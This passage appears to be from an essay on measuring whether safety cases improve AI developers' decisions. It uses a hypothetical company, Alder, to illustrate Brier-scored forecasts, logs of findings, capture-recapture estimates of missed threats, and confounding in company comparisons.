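Few developers can spare 64 teams, but all of them can keep better records of what their people believe. Before Alder's engineer starts on the safety case, she and the chief executive could each write down a set of forecasts with dates, then repeat the forecasts halfway through and at the end. The engineer's forecasts would show how her beliefs changed as she built the case. The chief executive doesn't build the case, so her forecasts just before and just after reading it would show how the document changed her beliefs, provided she makes both sets before discussing it with the engineer.

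The forecasts have to be about things Alder can check soon, such as "in the next unannounced night drill, staff will close the account within ten minutes". The Brier score then measures how far off each forecast was by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

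Suppose the staff fail the drill.

| When the engineer made her forecast | Probability that staff would succeed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 90% | 0.81 |
| Halfway through | 60% | 0.36 |
| After the work | 20% | 0.04 |

One drill proves little, because a bad forecaster can be lucky. With 30 forecasts, Alder could compare average scores. The scores can also reveal false assurance. If reading the case raises the chief executive's probability from 70% to 90% and the staff then fail, her score worsens from 0.49 to 0.81. If this happens across many forecasts, the document is making her more confident and less accurate.

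The engineer's forecasts might have improved anyway, since she could have heard about a new jailbreak on the news. Alder should therefore ask a few colleagues who aren't working on the case to make the same forecasts on the same days, as a small control group, though not a random one.

Acting on a good analysis can also worsen its score. If the engineer correctly predicts that staff would probably fail the drill, Alder may improve the monitoring before the drill takes place. If the staff then succeed, her forecast of a 20% chance of success gets a bad score of 0.64. Alder can avoid this by running the drill before changing anything, or by wording the forecast so that it applies only if the monitoring stays the same.

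Brier scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophe next year is 1%, someone who forecasts 0.1% will on average score only about 0.00008 worse than someone who forecasts 1%. The 0.1% forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but it would take thousands of similar forecasts to detect that from the scores.

The chief executive should record her intended decision at the same three points, including the planned release date and how sure she is. Her plan might go from "release on 1 June, 95% sure" to "release on 1 June, 60% sure" and then to "release three weeks later with automatic suspension". Without the middle entry, she may later remember having had doubts all along. The record would also show whether she postponed the release before the engineer found anything. If she did, the delay shouldn't be credited to the safety case.

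### A log of findings and later incidents

Forecasts show what people believe, but not which discovery changed their minds or what they did as a result. Alder could record these discoveries and actions in a log.

| Finding | How it came up | What changed | Would Alder have found it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring staff knew about the drill in advance. | A colleague asked while reviewing the argument. | Alder repeated the drill, automated suspensions and postponed the launch. | Yes, but only in the security team's August drill, after the launch. |
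| Testers earned the same fee whether or not they succeeded. | The engineer wrote out her assumptions. | Alder paid for success and repeated the test. | Probably not. |
| The case gave one filter two different names. | The chief executive read the finished case. | The engineer corrected the document. | It didn't matter. |
| Free hacking tools had improved since the novice trial. | The engineer checked a date. | Nothing yet. | Unclear. |

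The second column helps separate the process from the document, since some findings come up during the work and others when somebody reads the result. The third distinguishes changes to a test, a safeguard or a decision from changes to wording. A log with 40 wording corrections and no other changes would suggest that the company was mostly improving its documents.

The last column is the hardest to fill in honestly. The engineer has an interest in answering "probably not", so Alder should ask someone outside the project within a few days. It also shouldn't pay people by the number of findings, because they would soon pad the log with findings such as filters that have two names.

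After the release, Alder can compare real incidents with the threats it listed. Suppose it has 14 incidents in the first year, 11 of which were on the list. Nine of those got past the defences, and the engineers had dismissed the other two as unrealistic. The nine call for better defences, the two for more careful judgement about what is realistic, and the three that weren't on the list for a more thorough search for threats.

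That result probably makes the threat list look better than it is. Alder built its monitoring to detect the threats it had listed, so the monitoring is more likely to miss incidents of a kind nobody thought of. Reports from customers, outside researchers and other developers would help, because they don't depend on that monitoring. Alder should also count attacks that its safeguards stopped. Otherwise, a listed threat that the safeguards always stop will never appear in the records, and the engineer who listed it will get no credit.

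### Estimating how many threats nobody found

Before any incidents happen, Alder can estimate how many threats it has missed by having two teams list threats separately. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then catch more later. If most of the second catch is marked, they have probably already seen most of the population. Similarly, if most of the threats on one team's list also appear on the other's, the teams have probably found most of the threats.

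Chapman's formula, from 1951, estimates the total:

(first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (entries on both + 1) − 1

Suppose Alder's two teams find 18 and 15 threats, and nine appear on both lists. Together they have found 24 different threats.

(18 + 1) × (15 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1) − 1 = 29.4

The estimate is therefore about 29 threats, 5 of which haven't been found. Chapman's version corrects the simpler formula that Bloomfield used for his two language models. The simpler formula tends to be inaccurate for small numbers and doesn't work when the lists have nothing in common.

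*Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the estimate's uncertainty. For Alder's lists, the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 37 threats. The teams have already found 24, so between 0 and about 13 could remain.

Even this range may have too low an upper limit. Sangnawakij and colleagues applied several methods to newspaper reports of suicides in Cambodia. One newspaper reported 106 deaths and another reported 64, with 12 deaths appearing in both. The usual formula gave a range of 300 to 769 for the true total. A method that simulates many repetitions of the search, including the cases that neither newspaper reported, gave 360 to 941. In the study's simulations, this kind of method was consistently more reliable.

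The estimate also depends on which entries a judge counts as matches. One team may have written "stolen staff password" and the other "attacker takes over an employee's account". If a stricter judge decides that two of the nine matches are different threats, the overlap falls to seven and the estimated total rises to 37, with 11 unfound. Someone should also remove threats that aren't real before counting, because each team will invent different ones, which makes the overlap look too small.

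### Shared blind spots and the record in software inspection

Even if the teams search independently, as the formula assumes, some threats will be easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 threats, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 18 threats, 13 of which the other team also finds.

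(18 + 1) × (18 + 1) ÷ (13 + 1) − 1 ≈ 24.8

The two teams have found 23 threats and missed 17, but the estimate suggests that they missed only about two. It is too low because the large overlap came mostly from obvious threats. If the teams also share blind spots, the threats that neither could have found wouldn't affect the estimate at all.

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on inspections, in which people read a document to find its defects. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had inspected software requirements. They tried every combination of inspectors for each of eight documents, and could check the estimates against lists of the actual defects.

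With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and the estimates were generally too low. With three, even the best method was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. The real errors may have been larger, because the list of actual defects for some of the documents contained those that people discovered later in development, and they may have missed some.

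The jackknife, one of the better methods, uses the number of threats that only one team found. In the simplest version, Alder would multiply that number by the number of teams minus one, divide by the number of teams, and add the result to the number of threats already found. If four teams found 30 threats in total, and 12 of these were on only one list, the estimate would be 30 + 12 × 3 ÷ 4 = 39. When many threats are on only one list, a fifth team would probably find more.

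In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because its assumptions don't fully hold in software development. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Alder doesn't have such experience with a new kind of model.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) found a more favourable result in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. They simulated inspections under 48 sets of conditions and checked whether an estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. Chapman's formula was the best of the six methods they tried, and using it led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which they describe as the usual practice.

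The two studies are compatible, because a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the formula tends to estimate too low, an estimate of five unfound threats gives Alder a good reason to search again, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that the list is complete. But El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated the inspectors and chose their abilities, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on threats to AI systems.

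Capture-recapture has been tested more than it has been used at work. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most software research on the method had evaluated it, and that people needed to report on applying it. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) still thought it essential to test the method on naturally occurring defects before using it in real development.

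### What could make the results misleading

Planted flaws are a problem for the four-group experiment too. The idea of planting errors in software and counting how many of them people find is more than 50 years old, and Briand and colleagues cite an objection from 1987 that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Researchers can also plant only the flaws they can think of. An experiment with planted flaws may therefore show that safety cases help people find familiar mistakes, but developers worry more about unfamiliar ones.

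The effect on the comparison between groups is harder to predict. If the flaws are so easy that free-form reviewers find 18 of the 20, building a case can add at most two. If the flaws all concern missing assumptions, builders will do well because the researchers have chosen the kind of flaw that building a case is designed to find. A better source would be an old release whose flaws were discovered only later. Researchers could recreate the folder as it was before anyone knew about them and recruit people who haven't heard what happened.

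Comparing real companies avoids artificial flaws, but careful companies are more likely to choose structured methods and would probably have fewer accidents than other companies even without them. Suppose ten careful companies have two incidents a year each and ten careless ones have six, whether or not they write safety cases. If eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones write them, companies with safety cases average 2.8 incidents a year and those without average 5.2, even though the safety cases have no effect.

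| Companies | Careful | Careless | Average incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write safety cases | 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Don't write safety cases | 2 | 8 | 5.2 |

In this example, safety cases seem to cut incidents by almost half even though they have no effect. Graydon and Holloway raise the same objection to the argument that software standards must work because the industries that use them are safe. Several participants in a workshop they organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

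A developer could avoid this by randomly choosing which of its less dangerous releases get a full safety case and which get its usual review. But it would have few releases to compare, and the same engineers would work on many of them. An engineer who has learned from one release to ask whether staff knew about a drill will ask again on the next, even if that release is in the control group.

Counting accidents is the fairest test, but it takes too long when accidents are rare. Suppose safety cases halve a company's incidents from four a year to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 12 company-years of records with safety cases and 12 without, such as one year from 12 companies that use them and 12 that don't. If safety cases instead halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 50 to one in 100, researchers would need about 2,400 company-years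 of each kind. Both comparisons require roughly 24 events with safety cases and 47 without, so the second would require about 70 catastrophes.

Researchers also have to decide what it means for safety cases to "work". Graydon and Holloway list several ways a software standard might work. It might make particular mistakes less likely, teach developers good practice, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give an inspector the power to insist on a safer design. A rule that requires safety cases could have the same effects. The experiment with planted flaws measures only whether people find mistakes, so a rule could fail that test and still make an industry safer because the worst companies can't comply with it.

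Finally, a study needs to show how large the benefit is. Graydon and Holloway point out that knowing which of two standards works better isn't enough to decide whether an improvement is worth its cost. Alder has a number for the process effect, 6 flaws, but would still have to estimate how much harm those flaws would have done.

### What case studies can show

Habli and colleagues prefer experiments in principle but think case studies are more feasible. Running two forms of safety assurance on the same real project is expensive, and they doubt that senior managers would approve it. They also think tightly controlling an experiment's conditions could remove what researchers most need to see, such as how a complex system or an unhelpful organisation affects the work.

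Researchers have sketched a study of aircraft software that compares a safety case with a detailed list of hazards showing that every risk is low or tolerable, and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. They would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers came to understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then review reports of software-related safety events over five years of operation. Alder could make a similar comparison between a safety case and a good threat list, but it would have to rely on the early results, because the model would be obsolete long before five years had passed.

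A case study can help people choose between explanations, but it can't give a reliable figure for the average benefit. Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should compare rival theories of how safety cases produce their effects, instead of following the usual approach of testing whether a method has any effect at all. Safety cases almost certainly have some effect, good or bad, because they cost money that could have gone to other safety work.

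Writing an argument might help the engineer because it makes her think through each step. Or it might help mainly because she knows a demanding reviewer will read it, in which case any document written for that reviewer might work as well. If the thinking matters most, she should make discoveries while drafting, whether or not a review is planned. If the reviewer matters most, her discoveries should cluster in the days before a review and be rarer when none is planned. Alder's dated log would give some evidence of which explanation is right, and an observer sitting with her could check whether she recorded discoveries when she made them.

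A thorough search that finds nothing can also be informative. In an example from Habli and colleagues, researchers search several organisations and find no evidence that an accident has ever changed the high-level structure of a safety case. That result would count against the idea that companies use safety cases to learn from experience. At an AI developer, an observer could track each serious doubt from the person who raised it toward someone who could delay the release, and record where it stopped.

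This would require developers to give researchers access to real projects. Habli and colleagues warn against a common but weaker kind of case study that needs no such access, in which authors demonstrate a new method on an example they chose to illustrate it. This can explain how the method works, but it gives no reason to expect the same results in a company working to a launch deadline.
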